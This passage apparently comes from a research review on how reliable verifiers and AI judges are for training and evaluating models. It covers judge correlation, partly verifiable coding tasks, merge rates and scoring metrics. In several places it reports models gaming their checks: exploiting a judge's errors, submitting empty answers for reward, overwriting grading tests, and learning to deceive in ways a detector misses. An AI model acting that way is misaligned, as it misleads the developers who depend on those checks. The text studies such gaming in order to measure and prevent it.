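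Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until, or nearly until, the end.

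### How much of a gain transfers

The transfer ratio expresses the gap between claimed and real improvement as one number. Wan and colleagues define it as

transfer ratio = gain under verifiers not used in training ÷ gain under the training verifier.

Suppose the training judge's score rises from 50 to 60 and an outside panel's score rises from 45 to 49. The panel's gain is 4 points and the training judge's is 10, so the ratio is 0.4. The panel's lower starting score doesn't matter, because the ratio uses only the changes in score. A ratio of 1 means that the panel's score rose as much as the training judge's, 0 means that it didn't change, and a negative ratio means that it fell.

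The ratio is unstable when the training judge's gain is small. If the panel's gain is uncertain by 1 point either way, the ratio in the example is between 0.3 and 0.5. If the training judge's gain had been only 1 point and the panel's 0.4, the same uncertainty would put the ratio between −0.6 and 1.4. Developers should therefore always report both gains along with the ratio.

A single ratio can also hide a late decline. For example, 6 of the 10 claimed points might come in the first half of training, when the panel's score rises by 5, and the other 4 in the second half, when the panel's score falls by 1. The overall ratio is still 0.4, but the second-half ratio is −0.25, and stopping halfway would have produced a better model. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the ratio was negative from about step 240 onwards. Independent noise alone would leave the ratio roughly constant, so a falling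 ratio suggests that the model is exploiting the judge's other errors.

#### When the panel uses the same rubric

A panel of models can confirm a gain that isn't real if it grades with the same flawed rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had three models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

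On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. The rubrics therefore had a coverage gap, like those in test suites, that a better judge can't close. Models grading without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer short, accurate answers over long lists with errors, which may have exaggerated the reversal.

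#### When the verifier had little influence

A good transfer ratio is also weak evidence if the verifier hardly influenced the search. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an AI agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. The verifier checks the explanations, for instance by removing a data feature the agent called important and measuring whether accuracy drops. The paper measures the verifier's influence by dividing its average contribution to the search objective by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores.

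This "pressure ratio" was only 0.007 to 0.089 in Lee and colleagues' usual set-up, so the absence of gaming there is almost no evidence of robustness. Even when they raised the ratio above 40, the agent didn't learn to list fewer claims, which is an easy way to raise an average score. But the agent did list fewer claims when told to, and the search had lasted fewer than 20 steps without any feedback on the number of claims, so they don't count this result as evidence of robustness. The ratio can also mislead, because adding the same bonus to every design would raise it without changing which design wins.

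### Why more judges may not help

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would quickly become very reliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The most common label from 100 people counted as correct.

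The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. A standard formula converts *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

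The best single judge scored 71.8%, nearly as high as the panel. But a user without labelled answers wouldn't know which judge was best, and the average judge scored about 67.5%, so a panel protects against picking a weak one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

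The problem also occurs when judges compare chatbot responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones on its main dataset, and 2.89 and 3.36 on two others. A panel used for a transfer ratio has the same weakness and will confirm false gains if its members share the training judge's errors.

#### When majority voting lowers precision

Adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable, because a majority vote makes a wrong answer more likely to pass when most judges would accept it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 passed at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose a verifier sends each of nine calls to a randomly chosen judge and takes the majority verdict. A wrong answer that six of the eight judges accept passes a single call 75% of the time and the majority vote 95% of the time. If only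 two of the eight accept it, the vote instead cuts its chance of passing from 25% to 5%.

Precision depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so majority voting lowers precision on a task exactly when it raises the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.052, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, a factor of 1.026. For a solver that is right half the time, these rates imply that precision falls from 64.7% to 64.1%. The extra calls lowered precision on 61% of individual tasks but left average precision almost unchanged, so they used more compute without any clear benefit.

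On GPQA, nine calls instead cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%. The success rate with 64 answers per question rose by 4.8 points. Before paying for more judges, a developer can check which case applies by labelling a small sample of answers and comparing the factors by which the two acceptance rates change.

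## When a task called verifiable is only partly so

Adding judges can't catch a broken requirement that none of them checks. People call tasks such as fixing a bug "verifiable" because a program can check part of the work, but the label hides the part it can't check. The following test shows what is missing:

1. List everything the person who set the task wants, including requirements they wouldn't think to write down.
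2. Mark each requirement as checked by an executable procedure, checked by judgment (a person's or an AI model's), or unchecked.
3. Look for an answer that would pass every check and still break a requirement that matters, meaning that the person would reject the answer if they knew. If there is one, the task is only partly verifiable with that verifier.

A sudoku is fully verifiable because a program can check every rule. Most practical tasks are only partly verifiable by this standard, so a list of the unchecked requirements is more useful than the label "verifiable".

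### Fixing a security flaw

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. Calling it with 9.9 and an empty list crashed the program. The function checked whether both endpoints were text by adding the code numbers for their types, and a decimal plus a list gave the same total as two pieces of text.

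Two patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch reports an error whenever the function is about to read a non-text value as text. PHP is supposed to accept a mixture such as 9.9 and "0" by converting the text to a number, as the developers' patch does, but the defensive patch reports an error.

Suppose a maintainer wants to remove the flaw without breaking, slowing or complicating the program:

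| Requirement | Usual check | Mark | How a patch could pass and still fail the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported input no longer causes a crash | Run that input | Executable | Hard to do, unless the crash is intermittent |
| No related input triggers the same flaw | Often none | Unchecked | Block only the reported input |
| Everything else still works | Existing tests | Executable where tests exist, otherwise unchecked | Reject 9.9 and "0" |
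| The program is no slower | Often none | Unchecked | Add a slow check to every call |
| The code is no harder to maintain | A maintainer's review | Judgment | Satisfy a hurried reviewer |

The defensive patch shows that this task is only partly verifiable with the existing tests. PHP's developers added a test for 9.9 and "0" along with their fix, and the defensive patch fails it. But the new test doesn't check speed or simplicity.

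Patches often fail the second and third requirements. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The top three agents stopped the reported crash more than 97% of the time. When the researchers also tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, 75% to 82% of the patches passed. Only about half passed when they also checked that the program still worked correctly on harmless inputs. Agents tend to patch the point of the crash, and the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies elsewhere, so the drop is probably smaller for ordinary flaws. In *P2Patch* (2026), which used 101 known vulnerabilities, an automated attacker got around already validated patches in 41% of runs.

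A proof that a program's outputs are correct may not cover its speed. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models sometimes write and prove a simpler algorithm than the one requested. In one example, the program tracks which items belong to the same group but omits the shortcut that makes the method fast. Its outputs are correct, and the specification doesn't cover running time.

### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

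In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often patches that pass the tests fail a maintainer's review. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

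They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

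Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, which takes judgment to assess. Others were rejected because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, which better tests might have caught. The gap therefore comes partly from missing tests and partly from requirements that are hard to test.

The 68% also shows that the maintainers' judgment is fallible. If all 47 human patches deserved merging, the review had a true positive rate of only about 0.68. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can, and that the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's rates may be different. The maintainers ignored missing tests, though, which made the review more lenient than usual.

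Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year. This is weak evidence, because counting only the leading model at each date reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), came close to the requirement-by-requirement test. It graded each patch pass or fail on each requirement, such as core functionality, documentation and formatting, and counted a patch as complete only if it passed them all.

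Developers can turn some of a maintainer's judgment into explicit criteria, but this takes a lot of work. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down the standards they apply in review for it, including limits on performance and on how much a patch may change. Each task took more than 40 hours to create.

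### Code that works but isn't secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) scores security separately from function. Its 450 programming tasks are built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the task descriptions never mention security. Six leading agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent's code was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

In one task, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports data files. Its code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. The file reader it chose creates any kind of program object that an uploaded file specifies, which attackers can exploit. Two other models used a safe version of the same reader.

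The agents did best on flaws that careful programming usually prevents. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the flaw involved memory safety, such as reading past the end of a list, compared with 0.7% when it involved revealing private information. Preventing that second kind of flaw requires a policy about who may see what, and nobody had stated one.

The researchers then added one sentence asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions that were also secure rose from about 28% to 53%, with almost no loss of function. Stating a requirement can therefore help the solver a lot, but someone who runs only the functional tests still can't tell which working solutions are secure.

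Security tests alone aren't enough either, because a program that does nothing passes them all. Wu, Ge and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the code passes both sets of tests.

They deliberately chose difficult cases, so these rates don't show how much everyday AI-written code is insecure. Their security tests also cover only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passes may have others. However, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found a similar gap on a different benchmark, where more than 70% of agents' working solutions had exploitable flaws. *SecureVibe* (2026) suggests this happens because agents often stop once the functional tests pass, without planning or testing for unstated security requirements.

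### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A grader who only compares the first answer with an answer key would mark it correct and learn nothing about the method.

If the intended task is only to find the number, the answer key checks everything that matters. If the person wants a valid derivation, or a method that works on other problems, the key leaves that requirement unchecked, so the task is only partly verifiable. Training on the key would reward crossing out the 6s as much as valid reasoning.

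Microsoft's *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with flawed reasoning across open-source models, problem sets and sampling methods. Drawing more samples didn't fix this, and pass@N was especially vulnerable to it. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but reaches the right number by luck 5% of the time. With 50 attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer, so the problem will probably count as solved under pass@50.

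A verifier can sometimes test the reasoning indirectly by changing the problem. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes work by Helff and colleagues on tasks where a model must infer a general rule from examples. A checker that uses only those examples may accept an answer that lists them instead of stating a rule. Helff and colleagues instead check whether the answer still works on a logically equivalent version of the task. This can expose a list that fits only the original examples, but it doesn't check every step of the reasoning.

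### Checks that run but don't check the requirement

A requirement counts as checked by an executable procedure only if the procedure establishes that the requirement itself is met, not just something associated with it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) showed how large the difference can be. They studied what predicts people's preferences in seven fields, including code, mathematics, fiction and humour. Part of the prediction came from features that a program can compute, which they called "verifiable".

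All 940 of these features were audited after reviewers objected that a feature can be computable without being verifiable. Only 17 were executable checks of a stated property, and all 17 ran tests on software patches. Of the rest, 918 were statistics about the text, such as its length, and five were metadata or scores from trained models.

One program was supposed to assess the plot of a story. It measured the story's length, its number of paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" were about as common after the first third as in it, so a story with no plot could score well.

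The audit counted features used to predict preferences, many of them for stories and jokes, where few exact checks exist, so its result doesn't mean that only 2% of tasks called verifiable really are. The researchers tried to add executable checks in the other fields, but most of these checks applied to few texts. For instance, they could compare financial figures with official filings for only 0.6% of press releases.

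The same mistake occurs in graders for practical tasks. *Veritas* describes a data-processing task whose grader compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. A solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks.

### Fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, published in July, proposes three categories of task. They depend on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the input resolves:

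*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of it the input *X* removes. The rest, 1 − *R*\*, has two parts. One is uncertainty that more information could remove, and the other is uncertainty that depends on taste or other subjective factors.

- **Fully verifiable:** the input determines the output, as in arithmetic or code with a complete specification.
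- **Ideally verifiable:** more information would determine the output, as in medical diagnosis, where further tests can help.
- **Unverifiable:** some of the uncertainty is subjective, as in creative writing.

The categories help explain why an AI system might fail at a task. Missing information is a reason to ask questions or look something up, while a disagreement about taste may have no solution. But the categories are too clear-cut in three ways when used to decide what a verifier can check.

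A task can have a definite answer that nobody can reliably check. A program's code and how it runs determine whether an attacker can exploit it, but no test suite finds every flaw. Majumdar also treats programs as equivalent if they pass the same test suite. By that standard, the two PHP patches were equivalent until the developers added their new test.

The third problem is that any subjective uncertainty makes a task "unverifiable". Suppose an output has 10 bits of uncertainty. The input removes 6, more information would remove another 3, and 1 depends on taste. *R*\* is then 0.6 and could rise to 0.9, but the task is still classed as unverifiable, like poetry. Fixing the PHP flaw would also be classed as unverifiable if maintainers disagreed about style, even though a program can check that the crash is gone.

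*R*\* is a matter of degree, so the sharpness comes mostly from the labels. Majumdar also uses *R*\* to answer a different question, how reliable a model's output can be. A list of requirements is better for judging a verifier because it shows which requirements someone could add checks for.

### Measured deception and actual deception

AI safety research often uses a checkable goal as a proxy for a less checkable one. Suppose researchers want a model to deceive people less and measure deception with an automated detector on a fixed set of prompts. A program can check whether the detector flags fewer replies after training, but fewer flags don't show whether the model has become less deceptive in ways the detector misses or on other prompts.

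In a hypothetical example, 100 of a model's 1,000 replies are deceptive, and the detector flags 80 of those and no honest ones. After training, the detector flags only 20 of 1,000 replies. If it still catches 80% of deceptive replies, their number has fallen to 25. But the model may instead have learned to deceive in ways the detector misses. There could still be 100 deceptive replies, of which the detector now catches 20%. The measured rate of deception falls from 8% to 2% in both cases.

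"The measured rate fell" is therefore a fully verifiable claim, while "the model became less deceptive" is only partly verifiable. Researchers can check more of the second claim by creating situations in which they know the truth, having people examine replies the detector didn't flag, and using detectors that played no part in training. A model might still behave differently in situations the researchers didn't think of, or when nothing suggests it is being tested.

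This distinction matters if developers train AI systems to do safety research. They could easily reward a lower measured rate of deception, but that would also reward any method that makes deception harder to detect.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

One reply is that people can split a hard task into parts that are easy to check. This works very well for formal proofs, because a proof is valid if every step follows from earlier ones.

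Software doesn't have this guarantee. In the 30 large programming tasks of *SpecBench*, the visible tests covered individual features, and the hidden tests combined those features in ways the specifications already required. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for finding records, joining tables and grouping results. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. For example, its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

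The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's main text, or 28 according to its abstract. This figure applies to the runs with the largest gaps, not to a typical run, and the fit is loose, with an *R*² of 0.21. A likely reason for the trend is that larger programs have many more interactions between features.

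Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task and made little difference on several others. Some of the problem is therefore that features are hard to combine, even when the agent can see tests for the combinations.

Small errors add up even when the parts don't interact. If a task has 20 independent parts and each accepted part is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. Requirements such as speed, security and simplicity may also apply to the whole program, so checking each part separately doesn't cover them.

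Splitting is still useful because it makes errors easier to locate and leaves less for people to judge. But unless someone can show that correct parts guarantee a correct whole, the requirements should include a realistic test of the finished product. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of `make`, a standard tool for building software. It passed its own tests and more than 20 rounds of AI review, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this only when they tried to build the Linux kernel and other real software with it.

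## How to combine the three properties into a score

A developer sorting a million tasks can't read a list of unchecked requirements for each one, so they will want a single number. Each of the usual scores is right for some purposes and misleading for others.

### Scores based on error rates

The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the verifier matches a trusted reference. It is a reasonable score if both kinds of error are equally harmful and the audit has the same mix of right and wrong answers as the intended use. It fails when one class is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges that had to flag the 83 policy violations among 1,000 responses. In the table, a flag counts as an acceptance, and the last column adds a judge that never flags anything.

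| | Judge A | Judge B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (of 83) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Harmless responses flagged (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio (TPR ÷ FPR) | 5.2 | 7.5 | undefined |
| Precision | 32% | 41% | undefined |

The useless judge has the highest agreement rate. For comparing how often different models misbehave, Collot and colleagues instead recommend Youden's index, J. If a share *x* of a model's responses are violations, the judge flags a share TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*). When *x* changes, the flagged share changes by J times as much. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two models therefore appears as about 6 points with judge A and 5 with judge B, so A is the better judge for this purpose. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by a rescaled version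 of J found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the agreement rate. The simulation assumed that a judge has the same error rates on every model.

Youden's index (J) is the wrong choice for someone who plans to use the accepted answers. In another of their examples, judge A accepts 50 of 200 positive cases and 20 negative ones, while judge B accepts 40 positive cases and no negative ones. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so they prefer A. But if the positive cases were correct patches, 20 of the 70 patches A accepts would be wrong, and a maintainer would be much better off with B.

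The likelihood ratio suits someone who knows how often the solver is right, because passing the check multiplies the odds of a right answer by this ratio. The ratios of several checks can be multiplied together only if their errors are independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how far off the result can be when they aren't. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. With independent errors, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be right. If the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, and about 20 times as many wrong answers pass.

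This happens because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones. If 5% of wrong answers pass every check of a given kind, then no number of those checks can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by more than 20. Han derived these results from assumed error distributions, so they show how large the problem can be, not how large it usually is.

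Even for a single check, the likelihood ratio doesn't measure how many right answers the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 1% of right answers and 0.01% of wrong ones has a ratio of 100, but few people would want to use it because it rejects 99% of right answers.

Precision is useful for deciding whether to rely on an accepted answer, but it depends on the solver as well as the verifier. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 95%.

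Precision also leaves out the rejections, which may be more reliable than the acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that three kinds of verifier rejected. Public code tests rejected 82% to 91%, constraint checks on logic puzzles rejected 35% to 56%, and language models checking their own olympiad answers rejected only 9% to 13%. J for the self-checking models is therefore at most 0.13, but nearly every answer they rejected was wrong, so a developer could reasonably train on their rejections and ignore their acceptances.

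These differences partly explain why advice on verifiers conflicts. Gupta and Joshi note that Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritising precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. J is the better guide to how fast a model learns when the verifier's errors are random, while precision better reflects the quality of the outputs a user keeps. Neither measure is enough if the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors.

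### Multiplying soundness by coverage counts errors twice

Multiplying the sub-scores makes sense if each one is the probability that an answer meets a condition, given that it met the previous ones. Soundness and coverage usually don't fit this, because gaps in coverage cause false positives, which already lower soundness.

In a constructed example of the problem, a solver writes 2,000 answers, and 1,000 of them meet every requirement the verifier checks. Of those 1,000, 10% break a requirement the verifier doesn't check. The verifier accepts 95% of the answers that meet the checked requirements and 3% of those that don't. The last column replaces the 3% with 60% to represent a solver that searches for answers the verifier wrongly accepts.

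| Answers | Number | Accepted, ordinary solver | Accepted, under search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Break only an unchecked requirement | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Break a checked requirement | 1,000 | 30 | 600 |
| All answers | 2,000 | 980 | 1,550 |
| **Precision on the checked requirements** | | 950/980 = 0.97 | 950/1,550 = 0.61 |
| **Precision on the intended task** | | 855/980 = 0.87 | 855/1,550 = 0.55 |

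An auditor can correctly reach 0.87 for the ordinary solver in two ways. The first is to measure precision on the checked requirements and multiply it by 0.9, the share of answers meeting those requirements that also meet the unchecked one. The second is to judge every answer against the intended task. The verifier then accepts 125 of 1,100 wrong answers, an FPR of 11.4%, and precision is 0.87 without any adjustment. Multiplying this second figure by 0.9 gives 0.79, which is too low because it penalises the 95 accepted answers that fail only the unchecked requirement twice.

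Wan and colleagues use the second method. They count a run as a false positive if the robot passes the check for task success but breaks a separately stated safety rule. Someone who adopts this definition shouldn't apply a further penalty for coverage.

The first method can also mislead, because the 0.9 is a share of answers, whereas people usually measure coverage as a share of requirements. A test suite that checks half of the requirements would have a coverage of 0.5, but solvers may meet most of the unchecked ones anyway. When Rajan examined Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests check few of the stated requirements, only 3% of the passing runs were wrong. Halving the score of those tasks would greatly exaggerate the loss.

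Exploitability overlaps with soundness in the same way. In the example, replacing the ordinary FPR with the FPR under search lowers precision to 0.61. Multiplying 0.97 by 0.4, the share of wrong answers the verifier still rejects under search, would give 0.39, which isn't a useful probability. The 0.55 in the table is probably too high, since a solver under heavy search may also stop meeting requirements that nobody checks.

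### The weakest sub-score, or no total

Another option is to score a task by its worst property, which is appropriate when one serious flaw makes the task useless. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the development of an open-weight model, describes a rule of this kind. In one review of software tasks, AI models checked whether a solver could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether trivial solutions could pass. Three separate model calls assessed each criterion, and one valid negative judgment was enough to reject the task.

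Such a rule depends on the accuracy of each judgment. If each of the nine judgments wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, the rule would reject 37% of sound tasks (1 − 0.95^9). A developer with millions of candidate tasks may accept that loss, but the owner of a 100-task benchmark probably can't.

Using the weakest sub-score as the overall score can also rank tasks badly. For example, a task with sub-scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 ranks above one with 0.79, 1 and 1. This method also requires the sub-scores to share a scale, but catching 80% of mutants is not obviously as good as withstanding 80% of attacks.

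The last option is a profile, which lists the properties without adding them up. Its premise is that no single set of weights suits every use. The best evidence for this comes from medicine, where reviewers have long scored the quality of diagnostic test studies. In *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) weighted one 14-item checklist in five ways and applied each version to 28 studies of ultrasound in children.

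The five versions mostly agreed on the best and worst studies but ranked those in between differently. For one type of ultrasound, higher-ranked studies seemed to find the test less accurate under three versions, with no apparent difference under the other two. For the other type, higher-ranked studies seemed to find the test more accurate under four versions and less accurate under the fifth. The estimates were imprecise, so these differences may partly be noise. But a reviewer would normally use only one version and would not see that another led to a different conclusion.

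Profiles are harder to use than a single score. The OECD defends composite indexes as easier to interpret than many separate indicators, though it warns that users often misinterpret them. Collot and colleagues similarly object that two numbers can leave people unable to choose between judges. Someone must decide which entries matter for the intended use before a profile can sort a million tasks. It is better to make that decision openly, by setting thresholds for each use, than to hide it in a set of weights.

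A profile can be detailed even for a single answer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a certificate that lists each condition the answer has to meet, marks it "must" or "should", and attaches the evidence. It also states what kind of evidence is sufficient. To confirm that an agent sent a payment, for example, a verifier might accept the agent's log or require a check of the account. The verifier writes the conditions from the task alone, before seeing the answer, so an agent can't redefine success as passing the tests it was given.

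When a verifier gives scores, errors with different consequences can have separate entries. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests an exact verifier with one component damaged at a time and reports both a reward gap and a selection error. Reporting both is useful because a verifier that gives every answer the same bonus has a reward gap but still picks the right answer.

### Why every score depends on the solver

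A verifier's TPR and FPR can change with the solver, because different solvers make different mistakes. People often describe these rates, unlike precision, as properties of the verifier alone. Collot and colleagues favour Youden's index partly because it doesn't change with the share of positive cases, which is true if the positive and negative cases themselves stay the same.

A verifier's FPR is an average over the solver's mistakes, which is why the HumanEval tests described earlier passed a far larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. Youden's index, the likelihood ratio and precision all depend on the FPR.

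Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this pattern with AI judges across 12 benchmarks, where stronger solvers made mistakes that were harder to detect. In one of their cases, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solver improved. The TPR also varied, mainly with problem difficulty. The judge rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

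Doctors know this as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection in a practice where about 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have one. In a hospital study, the test detected 97% of infections and cleared 97% of people without one. At those rates, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection for this doctor's patients. In a study of the general population, the same test detected only 72% of infections and cleared 92% of people without one, which lowers the chance to 50%.

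The hospital patients were probably clear-cut cases, while the general population includes many people near the borderline. Adjusting for how common the infection is doesn't correct for this difference, because both calculations already use 10%. Results also vary between groups for real tests. In one study that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, an exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

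Measuring every verifier on the same standard set of wrong answers makes the verifiers comparable, but a verifier may accept the next solver's mistakes at a different rate. For most tasks, a score is therefore incomplete unless the solver is named. The main exception is a proved bound on worst-case soundness, which covers every wrong answer. Even then, the TPR depends on which right answers the solver writes, and the bound covers only the stated specification.

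### Four uses and nine metrics

Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a robot verifier, and their scheme applies fairly well to other tasks:

| Use | Source of the answers | What the verifier needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | A fixed collection, made without access to the verifier | Good average accuracy, with the two types of error counted separately | A model trains on failures |
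| Ranking | Ordinary sampling | Good average accuracy and calibration | Developers release the wrong version |
| Training reward | A model that learns from the verdicts | No weakness that a search can find | The model passes without doing the task |
| Runtime gating (approving actions as they happen) | A running system, with milliseconds to decide | No such weakness, and speed | Damaged hardware |

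The main difference among the uses is that errors tend to average out in the first two, while one rare weakness can make the verifier unusable in the last two. Which group a use belongs in depends on how people use the verifier as well as on the label. Picking the best of 1,000 answers is a form of ranking, but it is also a search for the verifier's mistakes. With a runtime gate, there may be little search for its mistakes if nobody trained the system against it.

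Wan and colleagues then propose nine metrics:

| Metric | What to report |
|---|---|
| **For curation and ranking** | |
| Number of independent attempts | The count behind every success rate |
| Error rate by type | False positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels for each |
| Type of attempt | Whether a person, a script or the system under test produced it |
| Agreement with people | The agreement rate, and how often two people agree with each other |
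| Calibration | The difference between the score and the observed success rate |
| Transfer to a new robot | The error on an unfamiliar robot minus the error on familiar ones |
| **For training and runtime gating** | |
| Transfer ratio | The share of the claimed gain that outside verifiers confirm, with both gains |
| Error over training | The verifier's error on attempts from the start and end of training |
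| False positives under search | Wrong attempts that a deliberate search gets accepted |

Outside robotics, the equivalent of a new robot is a new solver or a new kind of task. A tenth entry listing the unchecked requirements would also be useful, as long as nobody multiplies it into the error rate. If the people labelling the attempts consider the whole task, gaps in coverage will already appear as false positives, but without this entry readers won't be able to tell which requirement caused them.

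The last three metrics also take the most work. Wan and colleagues say that robotics researchers have not yet run the necessary search against a learned verifier.

### Should one exploit disqualify a task?

Evidence of exploitability can serve as a gate or a discount. A gate excludes any task on which an attacker succeeds. A discount keeps the task but lowers its score according to how much search pressure the verifier will face.

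The best argument for a gate is that training can turn a rare error into a common one. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI judge rewarded a model's answers to mathematics problems. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. Lowering the judge's score in proportion to how often it accepted empty answers at the start would have badly understated the risk.

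A strict gate can remove many tasks, though. Abrich cites an audit in which leading models, given only the task descriptions, exploited 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%). The share removed is much larger if the attacker can read the verifier's code. In the hardening experiments by Zeng and colleagues, such an attacker still broke 73 of 102 tasks after many rounds of repair, so a gate would have left only 29.

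Models in training also don't find every exploit that an attacker can. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, eight models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two learned to. The false positives in Zhang's experiment didn't become more common during training, although the models were small. Excluding every task that an attacker can exploit could therefore do more harm by removing useful practice than good by preventing exploits.

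The difference between a discount and a gate shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If an exploit works on 0.1% of independent attempts, a solver has a 1% chance of finding it within ten attempts, 63% within 1,000 and nearly 100% within 10,000. A discount based on these chances is negligible under light selection and almost as severe as a gate in a long training run. It may still understate the risk, because training can make an exploit more common once the model has been rewarded for using it.

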